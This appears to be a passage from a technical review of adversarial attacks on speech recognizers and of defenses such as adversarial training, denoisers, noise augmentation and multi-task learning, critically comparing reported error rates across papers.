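| Recognizer fine-tuned | 4.9 / 4.9% | 5.7 / 5.9% | 20.5 / 40.4% | 82.3 / 93.7% | 99.3 / 96.1% |
| Denoiser and recognizer tuned together | 5.1 / 5.3% | 5.7 / 5.2% | 6.0 / 12.2% | 21.4 / 79.0% | 55.6 / 92.7% |
| Denoiser tuned, recognizer frozen | 6.1 / 6.2% | 6.2 / 6.4% | 9.7 / 10.3% | 90.1 / 65.3% | 100.0 / 89.8% |

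The denoiser trained on stored attacks and the fine-tuned recognizer are within 1.2 points of each other in every column of the table, but a 500-step attack with a cap of 0.01 brought the denoiser's ground-truth WER to 94% and the recognizer's to 69%. The two systems with a jointly attacked denoiser also had similar WERs under PGD-7, at 12% and 10%, but reached 62% and 25% under the longer attack. A developer using only the table could reasonably pick the less robust denoiser trained on stored attacks, because it needs no attacks during training once the stored set exists.

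A low error rate under PGD-7 can therefore mean that the model resists attacks at this budget, or only that seven steps were too few to find the harmful noise. The model also trained on seven-step attacks, so it is best prepared for this test. In *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses for Speech Recognition Systems*, the same group had already described short PGD attacks as weak. The group used them only to raise the error rate and chose a stronger attack for producing a specific phrase.

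At one FGSM cap, 0.01, fine-tuning raised the ground-truth WER from 11.6% to 20.5%, even though that cap is inside the trained range. FGSM takes a single step based on the gradient at the original input. In an undefended network, that gradient may change direction well within the distance $\varepsilon$, which would make the step less effective. Adversarial training tends to make the loss smoother, so a single long step does more damage. If this explanation is right, the undefended model's low FGSM error did not show that it was robust.

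### Attacks above the trained range

Training used caps of up to 0.02. Within this range, plain fine-tuning protects steadily less as the cap rises, with ground-truth WER under PGD-7 increasing from 5.9% at 0.001 to 40.4% at 0.01. At 0.1, five times the highest training cap, it gives no protection. Under PGD-500, the attacker came slightly closer to the chosen sentence with the fine-tuned recognizer (target WER of 10.03%) than with the undefended one (16.47%), though on 100 utterances this difference may be chance.

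At a cap of 0.1, the systems with a denoiser were better than the plain fine-tuned recognizer at keeping the target sentence out of the transcript, even the one trained only on stored attacks. Their advantage may come partly from training on louder noise, since the stored attacks included caps of 0.1 and the plain recognizer had not been trained on noise this loud. None of the systems produced usable transcripts at this cap, where the best ground-truth WER was 83%.

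Joshi and colleagues point out that such attacks are easy to hear and that random noise of the same strength would also do considerable damage. This is a fair defense against an attacker who wants to go unnoticed, but it doesn't help against the loud sounds that other researchers played through loudspeakers.

An adversarially trained model can also fail against attacks that limit the size of the perturbation using a different measure from the one used in training. *Adversarial Attack and Defense Strategies for Deep Speaker Recognition Systems* (2020), which covers identifying speakers rather than transcribing them, reports that PGD training was the best of several defenses but was not effective against an $L_2$ attack.

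The results depend so much on the budget that averages over several budgets are hard to interpret. In their abstract, Joshi and colleagues report that the frozen version lowered ground-truth WER under PGD-500 by an average of 45.08 points, but the decrease was 72 points at a cap of 0.01 and 18 points at 0.1. For PGD-7, the abstract gives a "mean absolute increase of 22.3%", which would mean that the defense made recognition worse. The table shows a decrease of that size, from an average of 57.9% to 35.6%, and the results section also calls it a decrease.

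### Doubts about the 25% figure

The frozen version's ground-truth WER of 25.40% is the paper's strongest result, but there is reason to think a better attack would raise it.

All the test attacks were targeted, so the errors in the speaker's words were only a side effect. An untargeted attack, like those used in training, is designed to cause those errors directly. When the target WER is 100%, the targeted attack has failed to produce its target phrase after 500 steps, and it may cause far fewer errors in the speaker's words than an untargeted attack could. Joshi and colleagues did not test untargeted attacks, which they consider less of a concern for speech recognition.

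Of the shorter attacks at a cap of 0.1, one step of FGSM also did more damage to the frozen version than seven steps of PGD, with a ground-truth WER of 90% against 65%. An attack with more steps and the same budget should normally do at least as much damage. When it does less, researchers suspect gradient masking, in which the defense makes the gradients misleading without removing the harmful noise. No other system in the table has this reversal at this cap.

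A more benign explanation is that FGSM's noise may be louder than PGD's, since FGSM moves nearly every sample by the full 0.1, and loud noise causes errors regardless of its direction. An untargeted attack with many steps, several random starts, or an attack without gradients could show which explanation is correct. Olivier and Raj used a genetic attack for this purpose in 2022, but Joshi and colleagues ran none of these checks.

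Every fine-tuned system also used random noise, so the noise's share of the gains is unknown. This is less of a problem for the comparison because noise alone gave no protection at a cap of 0.01. It even made the targeted attack more successful, lowering the target WER from 41% to 16%, which is hard to explain.

The random noise mattered more at smaller perturbation budgets. With a budget of 0.001 and PGD-7, it reduced the ground-truth WER from 25.9% to 10.5%, and fine-tuning removed only another 4.6 points. Much of the apparent benefit of adversarial training against very quiet attacks therefore came from the noise.

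An attacker facing a defense that adds random noise should average the gradient over several draws of the noise. Olivier and Raj averaged over 16 draws in their 2021 experiments with such a defense. Joshi and colleagues don't mention averaging. An attack of 500 steps with a fresh draw at each would average out some of the noise anyway, but one of seven steps would average out very little.

The sample is large enough to support the main finding but not the finer ones. If the WERs of individual utterances typically differ from the average by 50 points, the average over 100 utterances would be uncertain by about 5 points in either direction. The gap between 69% and 25% is far larger than that, but the gap between 69% and 62% may be due to chance.

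Benign error rates vary less, but the differences are also small. The figures in the paper's two tables move in steps of about 0.05 points, so the test set has roughly 2,000 words, and the rise from 4.53% to 4.97% after fine-tuning amounts to nine extra errors. For each system that adds random noise, the paper reports one benign rate with the short attacks and another with PGD-500. The two rates differ by up to 0.32 points, presumably because the noise was different each time.

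### Later tests on end-to-end recognizers

Only a few researchers seem to have repeated this kind of white-box test on end-to-end recognizers, and nobody seems to have done so with a tuned denoiser, a frozen recognizer and a targeted attack with hundreds of steps.

Other experiments with adversarially trained recognizers use weaker tests. Kürzinger and colleagues used a single-step attack on theirs. *aaeCAPTCHA* (2022) adds adversarial noise to spoken CAPTCHAs to keep automated programs from transcribing them, so the attacker is the one who uses adversarial training. PGD training made every recognizer in the study better at solving the CAPTCHAs, but the noise in the 500 test clips was computed against DeepSpeech, not the retrained models. In *Beyond Waveform Robustness* (2026), Liao, Zhang and colleagues also attacked models with training defenses only indirectly, using a small Whisper model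 as a surrogate.

Two papers do compute attacks on the retrained model itself. In *MIXPGD*, Huq, Zhang and Hu (2023) trained a small CTC recognizer with recurrent layers on LibriSpeech. Nafez and colleagues fine-tuned Whisper and Wav2Vec2 on about 30 hours each of Polish and Portuguese, and included standard adversarial training as a baseline for their method. In the table, the first figure in each pair is for ordinary training and the second is for adversarial training with PGD.

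| Recognizer | Attack in the test | Benign WER | Ground-truth WER |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hybrid (Joshi and colleagues) | targeted, 500 steps, cap 0.01 | 4.5% → 5.0% | 98% → 69% |
| Recurrent CTC (Huq and colleagues) | untargeted, 100 steps, cap 0.00004 | 28.8% → 33.2% | 76% → 41% |
| Whisper, Polish (Nafez and colleagues) | untargeted, 50 steps, SNR 27 dB | 9.6% → 12.9% | 87% → 57% |
| Whisper, Portuguese | same | 12.5% → 16.1% | 84% → 58% |
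| Wav2Vec2, Polish | same | 12.2% → 17.3% | 86% → 54% |
| Wav2Vec2, Portuguese | same | 19.8% → 26.4% | 110% → 62% |

The undefended error rates for Whisper and Wav2Vec2 come from attacks that Nafez and colleagues computed on the public versions of these models. A white-box attack would probably have raised these error rates further, so the improvement in these four rows may be larger than the table shows.

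In every experiment, adversarial training removed a substantial part of the errors, but the transcripts under attack remained poor. The agreement between such different recognizers is better evidence than any single experiment. However, none of the papers includes repeated training runs to measure chance variation, and the budgets differ too much to compare rows.

Nafez and colleagues' figures are the most relevant to current systems. They allowed louder noise in training than in the test, partly to make up for training attacks of only ten steps. The training limit was 22 dB instead of 27 dB, which makes the cap on each sample 1.8 times as high. They also used momentum, so each step followed a running average of the gradients. More than half of the words were still wrong, even though the test budget was small. For speech with an RMS amplitude of 0.05, it corresponds to a cap of 0.0022, less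 than a quarter of the 0.01 in the hybrid experiment.

Huq and colleagues use an even smaller budget, with a cap of 0.00004. The paper does not make clear whether the cap applies to the waveform or to the mel features that the recognizer takes as input. If it applies to the waveform, it is only about one step on the scale of a 16-bit audio file. Within this budget, the number of attack steps hardly mattered. Going from 20 to 100 steps raised the PGD-trained model's ground-truth WER only from 39.6% to 41.0%, and a model trained on single-step FGSM did just as well, with 40.5% under PGD-100. The loss is probably close to linear over such a small distance, so one step finds most of the damage an attack can do. This doesn't carry over to the larger budgets of the other experiments.

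### Accuracy lost on clean speech

The benign WER rose in every row of the table. Compared with ordinary training, fine-tuning raised it by about 10% for the hybrid recognizer, 15% for the recurrent model, and between 29% and 42% for Whisper and Wav2Vec2. One extra error for every three is a serious drawback for a service that is rarely or never attacked.

The budgets probably account for some of the difference. Joshi and colleagues trained mostly on quiet noise, with a median cap equivalent to about 31 dB for the example speech, whereas Nafez and colleagues used 22 dB throughout. The amount of speech may also matter. Joshi and colleagues trained their recognizer on 960 hours, and Nafez and colleagues fine-tuned theirs on about 30 hours per language. The experiments also used different architectures and languages, so they cannot separate the causes.

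Training for longer didn't remove the loss of accuracy on benign audio. When Nafez and colleagues trained Whisper in Polish for eight epochs instead of four, benign WER fell only from 12.9% to 12.5%, still well above the 9.6% from ordinary fine-tuning.

A developer can also adjust how much the attacked speech counts in the loss. Nafez and colleagues varied this in their own method, which sums separate losses for clean and attacked speech. Raising the weight of attacked speech from two to six times that of clean speech increased Whisper's benign WER in Polish from 11.5% to 13.2%. The ground-truth WER under attacks from the public model fell only slightly, from 25.9% to 24.8%, and was lowest at a weight of four.

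Huq and colleagues report a method, mixPGD, that avoids almost all of the increase in benign WER. It computes the training noise from the sum of two losses. One is the usual CTC loss. The other, which doesn't use the transcript, measures how far the noise has moved the model's predictions from those for the clean audio, using a distance from optimal transport theory. The resulting model had a benign WER of 29.0%, 0.2 points higher than with ordinary training, and a ground-truth WER of 35.4% under PGD-100.

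The comparison with PGD training may not be entirely fair. As Huq and colleagues write the algorithm, mixPGD starts from random noise with a standard deviation of 0.0001, two and a half times the cap, and its step formula doesn't project the noise back under the cap. The model may therefore have trained on stronger noise than the models it was compared with. But stronger noise may not be the full explanation, because a version that used Kullback–Leibler divergence to measure the change in predictions presumably started from the same noise and did no better than PGD training (40.4% under PGD-100). The optimal transport term may help, but the evidence comes from one weak recognizer that gets more than a quarter of the words wrong even when it isn't under attack.

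## Adversarial examples as training data for noisy speech

The recognizers that Joshi, Huq, Nafez and their colleagues trained against PGD all became less accurate on unattacked speech. Other researchers use adversarial examples to make recognizers more accurate on such speech, especially when there is background noise, rather than to defend against attacks. They treat the examples as extra training data, like recordings with traffic sounds mixed in.

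### Why the most harmful noise might help with ordinary noise

The noise in a bus doesn't depend on the recognizer, so it isn't obvious why noise computed to harm one particular network should prepare that network for a bus. A first-order approximation gives a possible reason. If $g$ is the gradient of the loss with respect to the input, small noise $n$ changes the loss by about

$$L(x+n)-L(x)\approx\sum_i g_i n_i\ \le\ \varepsilon\sum_i|g_i|\qquad\text{whenever every }|n_i|\le\varepsilon .$$

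To first order, noise that changes each input value by at most $\varepsilon$ can raise the loss by at most $\varepsilon\sum_i|g_i|$, where $g_i$ is the gradient of the loss with respect to input value $i$. FGSM noise reaches this limit, so training on it works roughly like adding $\varepsilon\sum_i|g_i|$ to the loss, which penalizes the network for being sensitive to its input. If the sum becomes small, no small noise can do much harm, whether it comes from an attacker or from background sound such as a passing bus.

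Training on random noise of the same size reduces the model's sensitivity to small input changes much less efficiently, because most of the noise's effects cancel out. For an input of 440 numbers whose gradients all have the same size $a$, FGSM noise of size $\varepsilon$ raises the loss by $440\,a\varepsilon$. With random signs, the noise typically changes the loss by only $\sqrt{440}\approx 21$ times $a\varepsilon$, and is as likely to lower it as to raise it.

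One gradient step is enough when adversarial examples are used to train a model for noisy speech, since the penalty depends only on the gradient at the original input. Further steps find harmful noise that the first-order approximation misses. They matter against an attacker who searches for such noise, but not for background noise such as the sound of a bus, which isn't chosen to cause errors.

The argument applies only to noise small enough for the approximation to hold, and real background noise is often much louder. Experiments are therefore needed to show whether the method helps.

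### One FGSM step per batch

In *Training Augmentation with Adversarial Examples for Robust Speech Recognition* (2018), Sun, Yeh and colleagues trained the convolutional network of a hybrid recognizer to choose the right speech sound from about 2,000 classes, given 11 frames of 40 features each. The correct classes came from an automatic alignment of the transcripts with the audio, so the loss was an ordinary classification loss, without the complications of CTC or an attention decoder.

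For each batch, the training program first updated the weights on the original features. It then computed FGSM noise from the current weights, added it to the features, and updated the weights again with the same correct labels. The noise therefore changes as the network learns, unlike a stored collection of noisy recordings. Each batch takes two forward-backward passes if the program reuses the gradient from the first update, or three otherwise, compared with eight for PGD-7.

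The first test used Aurora-4, a collection of sentences read aloud from the *Wall Street Journal*. Sun and colleagues changed each feature by $\varepsilon=0.3$, a value they selected on separate development recordings. If the features were unscaled natural logarithms, this multiplies or divides the energy in each band by about 1.35, a change of about 1.3 dB. The baseline network was already trained on noisy speech. Its 7,138 training recordings came from two microphones and included six kinds of noise at SNRs of 10 to 20 dB.

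They also combined the method with teacher-student training. A teacher network learns from clean recordings. The student gets noisy versions of the same recordings and learns to match both the correct labels and the teacher's output for the clean version, weighted equally. The table gives the word error rates.

| Training | Clean | Noise | Different microphone | Noise and different microphone | Average |
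|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 3.21% | 6.08% | 6.41% | 18.11% | 11.05% |
| Adversarial examples | 3.51% | 5.84% | 5.79% | 14.75% | 9.49% |
| Teacher-student | 2.86% | 5.49% | 5.25% | 15.80% | 9.70% |
| Teacher-student and random noise | 3.62% | 5.69% | 5.60% | 14.89% | 9.48% |
| Teacher-student and adversarial examples | 3.08% | 5.42% | 4.89% | 13.09% | 8.50% |

Adversarial examples and teacher-student training together lowered the average word error rate (WER) by 2.55 points, or 23%. Adversarial examples accounted for roughly half of that, lowering the WER by 1.56 points on their own and by 1.20 points when added to teacher-student training.

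The random noise in the fourth row changed each feature by the same 0.3, but with a random sign. It controls for the extra updates and the presence of noise, and it lowered the WER by only 0.22 points beyond teacher-student training. So about one point of the improvement came from choosing the signs with the gradient, which is the paper's best evidence that the adversarial direction matters.

Adversarial examples alone helped most on recordings with both noise and a different microphone, which accounted for over 90% of the improvement in the average. On clean speech, they made the network slightly worse, with or without teacher-student training.

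CHiME-4, a collection of speech recorded on a tablet in buses, cafés, streets and pedestrian areas, was a harder test. With $\varepsilon=0.1$, Sun and colleagues lowered the WER from 30.6% to 28.8% on real recordings and from 26.6% to 25.2% on simulated ones. The WER fell for every kind of noise, but the overall relative reduction was only 5% to 6%, much less than on Aurora-4.

### A smoothness penalty without labels

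The same laboratory then worked on attention encoder-decoders. *Adversarial regularization for attention based end-to-end robust speech recognition* (Sun, Guo and colleagues, 2019) used adversarial examples as regularizers, which are terms added to the training objective to discourage overfitting. One was based on FGSM and the other on local distributional smoothness.

Miyato, Maeda and colleagues (2015), in *Distributional Smoothing with Virtual Adversarial Training*, had introduced local distributional smoothness for classifiers in general. It measures how much a small change $r$ to the input can alter the model's predictions:

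$$\mathrm{LDS}(x,\theta)=-\max_{\|r\|_2\le\varepsilon}\ \mathrm{KL}\big[\,p(\cdot\mid x,\theta)\ \big\|\ p(\cdot\mid x+r,\theta)\,\big].$$

KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two probability distributions are identical and grows as they become more different. Training maximizes the log-probability of the correct labels plus this smoothness weighted by $\lambda$.

The formula does not use the correct label $y$, because it compares the model's predictions only with each other. Suppose a model gives the sound "A" a probability of 0.9 and "B" a probability of 0.1, and noise changes these to 0.6 and 0.4. The divergence is 0.23 whichever sound is correct. If the speaker actually said "B", the same noise lowers the ordinary loss from 2.30 to 0.92, so FGSM would change the input in the opposite direction.

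A developer can therefore apply the penalty to recordings that have no transcript. This is harder with an attention encoder-decoder, which needs previous tokens to make its predictions. *General-purpose Adversarial Training for Enhanced Automatic Speech Recognition Model Generalization* (Kim, Shim and Chang, 2023) describes an earlier application to speech recognition that computed the noise with teacher forcing to keep the gradient stable. That version needs the transcript, even though the formula doesn't require one.

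The gradient at $r=0$ can't be used to find the worst $r$, because the divergence is at its minimum there and the gradient is zero. Miyato and colleagues instead start with a tiny random step, compute the gradient there, and scale it to length $\varepsilon$. Repeating this brings the direction closer to the one in which the divergence curves upward most steeply. On two small artificial datasets, one round worked about as well as several, so the method needs a similar amount of computation to FGSM. Ratajczak, Tschiatschek and Pernkopf (2016) applied the method to speech in *Virtual Adversarial Training Applied to Neural Higher-Order Factors for Phone Classification*, before the 2019 work on whole sentences.

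In 2019, Sun and colleagues tested their regularizers on Mandarin, measuring character errors instead of word errors. On AISHELL-1, a public Mandarin speech dataset, the character error rate fell by 18.4% on noisy recordings and 16.7% on clean ones, relative to ordinary training. On AISHELL-2, which has far more training data, the reduction was 7.0% to 12.2%.

The improvement on clean speech is surprising after the small loss on Aurora-4. It suggests that the model learned little that was specific to noise, since otherwise the noisy recordings should have improved much more than the clean ones. More likely, the regularizers reduced overfitting, which helps on any new recording. The smaller gains on AISHELL-2 fit this explanation, because a model trained on more varied data overfits less.

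### Compared with masking

SpecAugment, the most common data augmentation for speech, hides random stretches of time and bands of frequency during training. It takes almost no extra computation, so adversarial examples are useful to most developers only if using both works better than using SpecAugment alone.

Kim and colleagues tested adversarial training with Wav2Vec2, fine-tuned on 100 hours of LibriSpeech. They compared their own method, in which a small convolutional network alters the features, with Miyato and colleagues' virtual adversarial training. In Kim's method, the convolutional network learns to raise the recognizer's loss, while a penalty on the average squared change keeps the altered features close to the originals. The recognizer trains on both the original and altered features, and runs without the convolutional network after training.

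| Augmentation | WER, easier recordings | WER, harder recordings | Training time |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6.4% | 14.9% | 11.8 hours |
| Room echo | 6.3% | 14.7% | 23.1 hours |
| Speed changes | 6.3% | 14.6% | 34.3 hours |
| SpecAugment | 6.1% | 13.3% | 11.8 hours |
| SpecAugment and virtual adversarial training | 5.8% | 13.0% | 28.6 hours |
| SpecAugment and converter | 5.3% | 12.4% | 25.1 hours |

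Virtual adversarial training improved on masking by 0.3 points and more than doubled the training time. Even this small gain may not come from the adversarial noise. In another experiment, Kim and colleagues trained the converter only to keep its output close to the original features. After a few epochs, it returned its input unchanged, so the recognizer was training on two copies of the same speech. The WERs were 5.8% and 12.9%, as good as with virtual adversarial training.

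The full converter outperformed these copies by about half a point on both test sets, so the adversarial part of its training probably helps. But the copies alone account for nearly half of its advantage over SpecAugment. A fair baseline for any of these methods needs the same number of training examples as the method itself, as in the random-noise experiment on Aurora-4.

### Phoneme noise guided by augmented audio

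WAPAT, the method in *Robust Automatic Speech Recognition via WavAugment Guided Phoneme Adversarial Training*, combines adversarial examples with ordinary augmentation. The recognizer is a CTC model called SpeechLM, whose first part converts audio into vectors representing phonemes (the basic sounds of a language). WAPAT adds adversarial noise to these vectors rather than to the waveform or the log-mel features.

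For each batch, the program also makes an augmented copy of the audio with WavAugment, a set of tools for altering waveforms. It chooses one of five changes: a different pitch, recorded background noise, a missing frequency band, silenced stretches or simulated echo. The first part of the model, whose weights stay fixed, converts the original and the copy into phoneme vectors $z$ and $z^a$. The program computes the loss gradients $\eta$ and $\eta^a$ for these vectors and adds them, which gives a rough attack on each version. The final noise follows the gradient of

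$$L_{\text{CTC}}(z,y)-\mathrm{KL}\big[\,p(z+\eta)\ \big\|\ p(z^a+\eta^a)\,\big].$$

The first term makes the noise harmful. The second favors noise that keeps the predictions for the two attacked versions similar, so that the noise depends less on details of the original recording. The program takes one step, caps the change to each number at 0.01, and trains the model on the result with the correct transcript.

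The researchers fine-tuned SpeechLM on 100 hours of LibriSpeech audiobooks and tested it on CHiME-4 and seven other collections, including talks, meetings, parliamentary speeches and company earnings calls. They compared WAPAT with two kinds of augmentation, a denoising network called DEMUCS, and their own run of the 2018 FGSM method.

| Method | LibriSpeech, harder recordings | CHiME-4 | Average of the eight collections |
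|---|---|---|---|
| SpecAugment | 7.34% | 45.5% | 35.0% |
| FGSM method from 2018 | 7.36% | 46.1% | 35.0% |
| DEMUCS | 7.29% | 33.6% | 35.5% |
| WavAugment | 7.35% | 35.7% | 34.0% |
| WAPAT | 7.28% | 32.7% | 32.6% |

The averages in the last column are recalculated from the published WERs for the eight collections. The paper's own averages are up to 1.2 points higher for the competing methods, which makes WAPAT's advantage look larger. WAPAT's claimed 10% improvement over the FGSM method is about 7% by the recalculated averages.

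Ordinary augmentation accounted for most of the improvement in noise. On CHiME-4, WavAugment without adversarial noise achieved about three quarters of WAPAT's 12.8-point improvement over SpecAugment. WAPAT lowered the WER by another 3 points on CHiME-4 and 1.4 points on average. It had the lowest or joint lowest WER on all eight collections, though often by a few tenths of a point. Its accuracy on LibriSpeech was unchanged.

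In the WAPAT researchers' test, the FGSM method did slightly worse than masking on CHiME-4, where Sun and colleagues had reported an improvement in 2018. Sun and colleagues trained their network on noisy recordings, while the WAPAT researchers trained theirs on audiobooks. Perhaps small adversarial noise only refines a model that has already learned to handle real noise. The method may also have differed, since the WAPAT researchers describe it as changing the waveform, whereas Sun and colleagues changed the features.

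It is unclear how much the guidance itself contributes. The published average was 36.5% without adversarial training, 35.2% with unguided phoneme noise and 32.6% with guided noise, but the unguided version never used the augmented audio. The researchers do not report training on augmented audio with unguided noise, a test that would show whether the second term in the formula is necessary.

### Changing the strength during training

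The best noise strength varies between experiments. The 2018 experiments used 0.3 for one dataset and 0.1 for the other. For WAPAT, raising the noise limit from 0.005 to 0.01 lowered the published average WER from 34.4% to 32.6%, but raising it to 0.015 increased the WER to 33.2%.

*MetaCORA* (Dai, Chan and colleagues, 2026) adjusts the size of the adversarial perturbation while the model is training. It fine-tunes Whisper for Hong Kong Cantonese, for which little transcribed speech exists. The method combines adversarial training with contrastive learning, which moves the internal features of matching examples closer together and those of different examples further apart. It also adjusts the optimization step size and the temperature of the contrastive loss, which controls how strongly that loss concentrates on the hardest examples. All three adjustments are based on the model's performance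 on validation data. The method doesn't calculate how each setting affects the whole course of training, which would require differentiating through many updates.

Dai and colleagues report that their method had a lower word error rate (WER) than standard Whisper fine-tuning, commercial recognizers and systems based on large language models. The advantage persisted in noise, and removing any one component made the results worse. The contrastive loss and the adjustable settings also contribute, so the comparison with standard fine-tuning doesn't measure the benefit of adversarial examples alone.

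### Resistance to attacks

The 2018 experiments and the work on WAPAT and the converter included no attacks on the trained recognizer. The 2019 gains on Mandarin were likewise measured on clean and noisy speech. Dai and colleagues examined adversarial examples and found that training moved the internal features of these examples closer together, but they did not report an error rate on them. Kürzinger and colleagues, who also presented retraining as a way to improve ordinary accuracy, did attack their models, but only with a single-step method.

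The nearest measurement comes from speaker verification, in which a system decides whether a voice belongs to the claimed speaker. Wang, Guo and colleagues (2019) used the same two regularizers as the Mandarin work. The FGSM regularizer lowered the equal error rate, at which false acceptances and false rejections are equally common, by 19% on ordinary recordings and 30% on adversarial ones. Local distributional smoothness lowered it by 6% and 22%, respectively. So training of this kind can give some protection, at least against attacks as simple as those used in training. It may give little protection against a longer attack, as the experiments of Joshi and colleagues showed.

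A noise test uses sounds that are unrelated to the model's weights. By the approximation at the start of this section, FGSM noise added to a three-second command of 48,000 samples is about 220 times as harmful as typical random noise of the same size, if the gradients are equal. Recorded noise isn't random in this sense, but it is very unlikely to come close to the worst direction by accident. A model can therefore do well on every café and bus recording in the test set and still be easy to attack.

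Even a large, real improvement in robustness might barely hinder an attacker. Suppose training halved every gradient of the loss. Small background noise would then do half as much harm, but an attacker could restore the original harm by doubling the amplitude of the adversarial noise, which lowers the SNR by 6 dB. An attack that had worked at 40 dB would need an SNR of 34 dB, which is still within the range Olivier and Raj consider imperceptible.

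## Robustness from training without attack examples

Adversarial training is slow and usually makes recognizers less accurate on unattacked speech. Developers already use training methods with smaller drawbacks that might also hinder attackers, such as mixing background noise into the recordings or training on far more speech. Adversarial training is worth using only if it protects recognizers clearly better than these methods do.

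The methods that need less compute change only the model's weights, so a white-box attacker who computes gradients on the finished model automatically accounts for the defense. Some of the apparent robustness in the experiments below may still come from attacks that were too short or badly tuned.

### Noise, echo and speed changes

Pizzi, Pizarro and Fischer (2024), in *Reassessing Noise Augmentation Methods in the Context of Adversarial Speech*, trained four recognizers three ways on the same 100 hours of LibriSpeech. The first version of each recognizer used only the clean recordings. The second used them at three speeds (5% slower, normal and 5% faster). The third combined the speed changes with recorded background sounds at random signal-to-noise ratios and with simulated echo in a tenth of the files.

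The four recognizers were a CTC model built on a pretrained Wav2Vec2, a transformer, and two attention models with recurrent layers. The last two differed in their language models and in the number of word pieces they could output. The researchers ran Carlini and Wagner's targeted attack on 300 recordings per model, with up to 3,000 steps. Each table cell lists the results for no augmentation, speed changes only, and all changes together.

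| Recognizer | WER on noisy speech | Targeted attack: success | Targeted attack: segmental SNR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wav2Vec2, CTC | 5.4 / 5.1 / 5.1% | 100 / 99.6 / 100% | 18.5 / 14.1 / 18.3 dB |
| Recurrent, 5,000 word pieces | 19.5 / 20.0 / 11.5% | 88 / 86 / 74% | 9.3 / 9.5 / 6.7 dB |
| Recurrent, 1,000 word pieces | 21.1 / 20.0 / 14.4% | 98 / 99.6 / 96% | 19.4 / 18.8 / 15.9 dB |
| Transformer | 19.9 / 19.5 / 18.9% | 100 / 100 / 100% | 28.9 / 27.2 / 27.6 dB |

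The full augmentation helped the two recurrent models most, both in ordinary noise and under attack. The attacker needed noise about 3 dB louder against them, an amplitude increase of 36% for one model and 49% for the other. The difference was 1.3 dB for the transformer and only 0.3 dB for Wav2Vec2.

The largest change in the table is hard to explain. Attackers needed noise 4.5 dB louder against Wav2Vec2 when it was trained with speed changes alone, but nearly all of this protection disappeared when the training also included noise and echo. Chance differences between training runs are a likely cause, since each condition had only one model. The study's significance test compares attacks on two finished models, so it can't show whether a second training run would give the same result. If chance can produce a 4.5 dB gap, it could also have produced the 3 dB gaps for the recurrent models.

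Pizzi and colleagues recommend noise augmentation as a standard part of training, which is reasonable because it takes little extra computation and often helps a great deal in real noise. But their conclusion that it improved robustness to attacks "across the board" is too strong for these results.

The choice of recognizer mattered far more than the augmentation. Without augmentation, the attack on the transformer was almost 20 dB quieter than the attack on the first recurrent model, and the attacks on the two recurrent models differed by 10 dB.

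### Louder attacks and fixed budgets

Suppose $r(x)$ is the amplitude of the quietest noise that makes an attack on recording $x$ succeed. The success rate within a fixed budget $\varepsilon$ is then the share of recordings for which the budget is large enough:

$$\text{success}(\varepsilon)=\Pr\big[r(x)\le\varepsilon\big].$$

A defense that raises the average of $r(x)$ lowers the success rate only at budgets near the values of $r(x)$. For the second recurrent model, the average segmental SNR of the attack fell from 19.4 to 15.9 dB. With or without the defense, an attacker would probably succeed almost every time if allowed to go down to 5 dB and almost always fail if required to stay above 35 dB. The 3.5 dB improvement matters to a defender whose limit lies between these extremes.

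The attack also gives only an upper bound on $r(x)$, because the optimizer may stop before it finds the quietest noise. If augmentation slows the optimization, the noise found after 3,000 steps will be louder than without augmentation, even if equally quiet noise still exists.

Attacks with a fixed noise level avoid both problems. A page of audio samples from the project, *Comparative Study on Noise-Augmented Training and its Effect on Adversarial Robustness* (maintained by the user matiuste), includes two recordings under the genetic attack, which uses no gradients. At the same segmental SNR, full augmentation lowered the WER from 57% to 29% on one recording and from 58% to 33% on the other. These are only two hand-picked recordings, but they suggest that the protection doesn't depend only on gradients being hard to use.

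The page also includes the Kenansville attack, which removes the weakest frequency components of the speech without using any information about the model. The fully augmented model made fewer errors on both sample recordings, but on one of them the distortion was also 8 dB weaker. The attack is also a mild test, because Olivier and Raj found that it barely raised the WER of their seven recognizers on LibriSpeech unless the SNR fell below 20 dB.

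In one sample from the targeted attack, the speaker says "but you know more about that than I do sir", and the attacker wants "yes my dear Watson I have solved the mystery". The fully augmented model wrote "yes my dear child I am afraid of the elements". The target WER of 56% counts in the model's favor because the attack failed to produce the attacker's sentence, but the ground-truth WER is 100%. The 2024 paper reports only target WER for the attacks, so it doesn't show whether augmentation kept any transcripts usable.

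### Several tasks for one encoder

The experiments in *Hear No Evil* concern multi-task learning, in which one encoder serves several outputs. The researchers fine-tuned a pretrained Conformer on about 260,000 Common Voice recordings of speakers with US or Indian accents. The encoder fed a CTC output, an attention decoder and a classifier that predicted the accent. The training loss combined all three:

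$$L=a\big[c\,L_{\text{CTC}}+(1-c)\,L_{\text{att}}\big]+(1-a)\,L_{\text{accent}}.$$

Setting $a=1$ turns off the accent task, and $c$ divides the remaining weight between the two kinds of transcription.

An encoder trained for one task can rely on details of the audio that predict the right answer but that a tiny change can reverse. The researchers expected an encoder trained for several tasks to learn features that are harder to manipulate. CTC and attention both transcribe, so they may well depend on the same fragile details. Recognizing an accent is a different problem with one answer for the whole recording, so training on it rewards the encoder for keeping other information.

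The attack was targeted PGD, and its targets were nonsense Latin sentences of about the same length as the real ones. The perturbation's $L_2$ norm was limited to 2.0, which allows an SNR as low as 20 dB for a 10-second recording with an RMS amplitude of 0.05. The table gives target WER, the error rate measured against the attacker's sentence, so higher values mean the attack was less successful. The two transcription tasks had equal weight in models trained on both, and the accent task had 30% of the total weight in models that included it.

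| Tasks in training | Output used for the transcript | 500 steps | 1,000 steps | 2,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CTC | CTC | 37.5% | 15.2% | 7.1% |
| Attention | attention | 93.4% | 72.3% | 49.8% |
| CTC, attention | both | 61.6% | 37.5% | 20.4% |
| CTC, attention | attention | 100.0% | 81.3% | 63.3% |
| Attention, accent | attention | 97.6% | 78.1% | 57.8% |
| CTC, attention, accent | attention | 100.7% | 85.1% | 67.0% |

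After 2,000 steps, the model with all three tasks was 59.90 points better than CTC alone and 17.25 points better than attention alone. About 43 of the 60 points over CTC come from decoding with attention instead. That change requires no second task, so the first figure overstates the benefit of multi-task learning.

Most of the 17 points came from adding CTC. Adding the accent task contributed less than 4 points, and its effect depended on the weights. At a weight of 10%, it lowered the attention model's target WER from 49.8% to 47.3%. It also lowered target WER for the model with both transcription tasks when CTC had a weight of 0.3 instead of 0.5. This is only weak evidence that very different tasks make attacks harder, especially since the best result is the highest among 13 trained models.

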